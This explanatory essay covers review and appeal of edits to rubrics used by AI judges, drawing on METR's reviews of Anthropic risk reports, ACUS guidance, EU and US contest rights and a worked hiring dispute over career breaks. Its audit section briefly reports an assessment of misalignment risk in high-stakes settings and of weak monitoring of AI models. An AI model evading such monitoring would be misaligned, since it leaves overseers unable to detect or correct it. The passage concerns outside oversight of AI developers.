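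The editor should also give a reason specific enough to check. "Improves clarity" would fit almost any edit. With a reason like "Judges disagreed about answers that gave no deadline for seeing a doctor", the reviewer can check whether the judges did disagree and whether the changed verdicts are on those answers. If the edit also changed verdicts on answers where the judges had agreed, it had an effect that the editor didn't mention.

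If an edit to the rubric changes 40 medical verdicts, 38 of them from fail to pass, the rubric has become more lenient on medicine. The reviewer should read some of those 38 answers and decide whether they deserve to pass. If the changes are evenly split between the two directions, the reviewer should still read some from each, in case the edit favours one kind of answer over another.

Someone other than the editor should choose the test cases. Even an honest editor tends to test a new wording on the cases that prompted it, where it is most likely to work.

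### Internal reviewers, auditors, regulators and courts

| Reviewer | Access | Independence | Power to reverse a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reviewer | Can see everything, before the change takes effect | Low, since the company employs both editor and reviewer | Can block the edit if the company allows it |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the company agrees to show | Depends on payment, personal ties and the right to publish | Usually none |
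| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Independent of the company, but open to political pressure | Can order changes if a law covers the rubric's use |
| Court | Evidence that the parties obtain, usually after the harm | High | Can overturn a decision if someone with standing sues |

Several recent reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, show how much the terms of an outside review matter. The reports concern the dangers of Anthropic's models, not its rubrics, but anyone auditing a rubric would have to settle similar terms.

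Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, which contained material missing from the public version. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and the unpublished examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company commented and kept its conclusions.

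In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. METR saw much more for its next assessment, but the public could check less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

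Redactions make both the company and the reviewer harder to judge. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outside scientists can tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra, who works at METR, acknowledges that METR can't publish everything.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR (2026) nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in a review of an earlier risk report, concluding that the report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. But METR could not make Anthropic change anything, so Gyges is right that it lacks power.

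A company that hires an auditor for its rubrics could let the auditor choose the cases, run both versions of the rubric on them and publish the number of verdicts that change. The company could redact the rubric's wording but not those counts, and the auditor could publicly note every redaction. A fixed contract would stop the company from dismissing the auditor after an unwelcome finding.

### A fair chance to seek a change in guidance

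Even a good reviewer will miss problems that are obvious to the people affected. The Administrative Conference has advised US agencies on how to hear those people's objections to guidance, in Recommendation 2017-5 for policy statements and Recommendation 2019-1 for interpretive rules. Agencies may decline to follow either recommendation.

For both policy statements and interpretive rules, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) recommends giving people a "fair opportunity" to argue that the agency should change or withdraw its guidance. It also recommends letting people propose another lawful approach if they disagree with a policy statement, or request a waiver, an exception for their own case, if they disagree with an interpretive rule. Managers may still require front-line staff to follow the guidance, as long as more senior officials can depart from it.

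When front-line officials refuse to make an exception, ACUS's 2017 recommendation suggests that a senior official who is not their direct superior hear the appeal, since superiors have reasons to back their own staff. The 2019 version specifies only a higher-level official. If the agency accepts an argument that would help other people too, it should publish its reasons so that they can use the same argument.

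A formal right to appeal may not be enough because, as ACUS points out in the 2019 recommendation, an appeal can cost so much that people have no fair opportunity to use it. Neither recommendation sets a deadline for the agency to answer, so an agency could offer a generous procedure and still leave an applicant waiting for a year.

### A complaints procedure for rubrics

A company could adapt the recommendations by adding deadlines and written replies. The periods here are illustrative:

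1. When the company announces a change, it names a contact and the published principle that the rubric serves.
2. A complainant describes a verdict or a pattern of verdicts and asks for a waiver, a new wording or the old rubric. She doesn't need to have seen the text.
3. Within five working days, the company names a reviewer who neither wrote nor approved the edit.
4. Within 15 working days, the reviewer replays the frozen case set, along with new cases that resemble the complaint.
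5. Within 30 working days, the reviewer sends a written decision that gives reasons and the number of flips.
6. The complainant can appeal to someone outside the reviewer's chain of command, who has another 30 working days to reply.

If the company misses a deadline, the complaint goes straight to the appeal stage. Restoring the old rubric automatically would put more pressure on the company, but it would also reward anyone who flooded it with complaints.

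A waiver works for a rejected application but does little for a rubric used to train a model, because correcting one preference label among thousands has almost no effect on the model. The reviewer should therefore be able to keep the disputed labels out of the next training run until the company has decided.

### Who can bring a complaint

A rejected applicant can complain about the decision even if she doesn't know the reason for it, but a chatbot user has no decision to contest and seldom knows that a rubric influenced the answer.

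US federal courts would probably not hear such a user's case against a rubric edit. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list that included terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that 1,853 of them could seek damages because the company had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 had no concrete injury, since the false label had stayed in the company's files. A chatbot user would struggle to show which answer an edit had changed, let alone what harm the change had caused.

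A company's own procedure can be more open than a court:

| Who complains | What they can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People whose work or application the judge graded | Their own verdict | They rarely complain about a verdict in their favour |
| Groups affected by the verdicts | Patterns across many people | They may lack data |
| Staff | The edits and the reasons for them | They may fear losing their jobs |
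| Designated auditors | Whatever their terms allow | They may depend on the company |

If only the people being graded can complain, their complaints will tend to make the rubric more lenient. A landlord whose advert a platform removes will object, but tenants misled by an advert it wrongly approved may never learn that a rule changed. ACUS noticed a similar imbalance in government. People an agency doesn't regulate often have no chance to comment on guidance except when the agency adopts it, so they need to hear about a change early.

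Groups can help bring challenges, but the veterans' association had to identify a member whom the knee rule would affect, and a patients' group could hardly name someone whose chatbot answer had changed because of one rubric edit. A company could instead accept a group's complaint whenever rerunning past cases under the edited rubric changes verdicts in the subject the group works on.

Staff and auditors are the most likely to notice a problem with a training rubric. California has protected some whistleblowers at the largest AI developers since January 2026, but mainly when they report catastrophic risks or violations of the state's AI safety law. An engineer who reports that a rubric has started to reward flattery would probably not be protected. An auditor should therefore be able to open a review without waiting for a complaint.

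### Legal rights to contest an automated decision

Europeans have the broadest rights to challenge automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone a loan. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person or if the person explicitly consents, but the person can then insist on human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

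In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself count as a "decision" if a lender relies on it heavily. An AI judge's score could count as one for the same reason, even when a person signs the rejection letter. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people are entitled to a meaningful explanation of how the software used their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

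Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by a decision a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in it and its main elements. The right covers decisions that rely on most kinds of high-risk system and have legal or similarly significant effects, if the affected person believes the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it can apply when a human made the final decision, but it does not let anyone demand a different outcome.

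Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. The postponement of the high-risk rules appears to leave that date unchanged, but it delays the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. A company could therefore argue that nobody can use the Article 86 right for hiring decisions until 2 December 2027.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments but not private companies. A department must assess a system's likely impact before using it, publish the results, and tell people how they can challenge a decision. Systems with moderate or greater impact also need review by qualified experts. The department must update its assessment when the system's functionality or scope changes, though staff could reasonably disagree about whether rewording a prompt counts as such a change.

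The United States has no general federal right to contest an automated decision, but some states have passed laws on such decisions. From 1 January 2027, California will require many larger businesses to give notice when software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in important decisions about jobs, loans or housing. People will be able to ask how the software reached its result and often to opt out, though in many cases a business can instead offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to disclose their use of AI in hiring and similar decisions. Colorado passed a right to appeal in 2024, but lawmakers postponed it before it took effect.

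These laws mostly concern decisions about particular people. A rejected applicant might get a human to reconsider her case without anyone examining the rubric edit that caused the rejection. A rubric used only to train a chatbot would usually fall outside these laws because it grades the chatbot's answers rather than people.

### Delay, abuse, secrecy and shared bias

Complaints could slow repairs, especially if each one suspended an edit. The company can reduce the delay by keeping the new version in use during a review, unless the reviewer finds that it is probably causing serious harm. Some delay will remain, because the people who check complaints are often the ones who know how to fix rubrics.

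Some people will complain for tactical reasons. A spammer might dispute every removal to learn where the limits are, or a company might try to get a rival's products marked down. ACUS accepts that agencies can deal briefly with requests made in bad faith and need not answer repetitive ones in detail. A company can likewise combine complaints about the same edit and decide them on the evidence from one replay, without giving identical complaints more weight than one good example.

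Written replies could also reveal the wording of safety rules, such as one that blocks instructions for making a poison. The reviewer can confirm which general policy applied and give the exact wording only to an auditor bound by confidentiality, much as European courts can examine trade secrets without publishing them. The complainant must then trust the auditor, so this exception should cover only rules that would be dangerous to reveal.

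Shared bias is harder to deal with. Suppose two reviewers each miss one harmful edit in five. If their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only one in 25. If they have the same blind spots, they will miss one in five, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Using the same AI model to write and review an edit could create this problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of one of its risk assessments. Such a review can be useful but is no substitute for an outsider's view.

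Publishing separate reviews makes shared assumptions easier to find. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with two reviews, one internal and one by METR. For a rubric, the company should also ask people from the affected groups to label some of the test cases, because two experts may agree on a standard that those groups would reject.

### A dispute over career breaks

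Suppose a delivery company uses an AI judge to decide which applicants to interview for a scheduling job. Its website promises to consider "all your relevant experience, whenever you gained it". The rubric originally required "substantial experience", but an editor changed this to "at least three years' continuous experience" because, she recorded, judges disagreed about the word "substantial". She tested the edit on 50 applications she had picked herself, found that no decisions changed, and classed the edit as routine.

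Five weeks later, the company rejects Ana for lacking three years' continuous experience. She has worked as a scheduler for four and a half years, with a 14-month break in the middle to care for her father. She asks the company to interview her and to remove the word "continuous".

The company names a reviewer three working days later. The reviewer reruns 600 past applications that another team chose at random, and finds that the edit changed 48 verdicts, or 8%. Thirty-six changed from pass to fail, and 27 of those were for applicants with career breaks. None of the editor's 50 test applications came from someone with a career break.

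The editor says she wanted to exclude people who had done only a few weeks of scheduling here and there. She also thinks recent practice matters because the software changes quickly. The reviewer accepts the first aim but points out that the rule doesn't test for recent practice. Someone with three unbroken years that ended in 2015 would pass, while Ana fails. The recorded reason explains why the editor specified three years but not why they had to be continuous, and the continuity requirement conflicts with the promise on the website.

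The reviewer tries "at least three years' experience in total" on the same applications:

| Applications | Passed under the original text | Passed under the disputed edit | Passed under the new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 with a career break | 36 (40%) | 9 (10%) | 34 (38%) |
| 510 without one | 204 (40%) | 207 (41%) | 200 (39%) |
| All 600 | 240 (40%) | 216 (36%) | 234 (39%) |

On the 25th working day, the reviewer sends Ana a written decision with these figures. The company adopts the new wording and invites her to an interview. It also regrades the 400 applications it received while the disputed edit was in force, because a waiver for Ana alone would not help others with career breaks who never complained. Applicants who already have interviews keep them, since they may have made plans around them.

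The editor can still propose requiring recent experience. She would need evidence that recent experience predicts good work, and the company would have to announce the requirement as a new policy and change the promise on its website. The company should also take legal advice, because women are more likely than men to have taken career breaks, so the requirement could be unlawful discrimination.

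The company had planned to train a cheaper screening model on the verdicts from those five weeks. The reviewer has the engineers swap in the regraded verdicts before training, so that the new model doesn't learn to reject people for career breaks.
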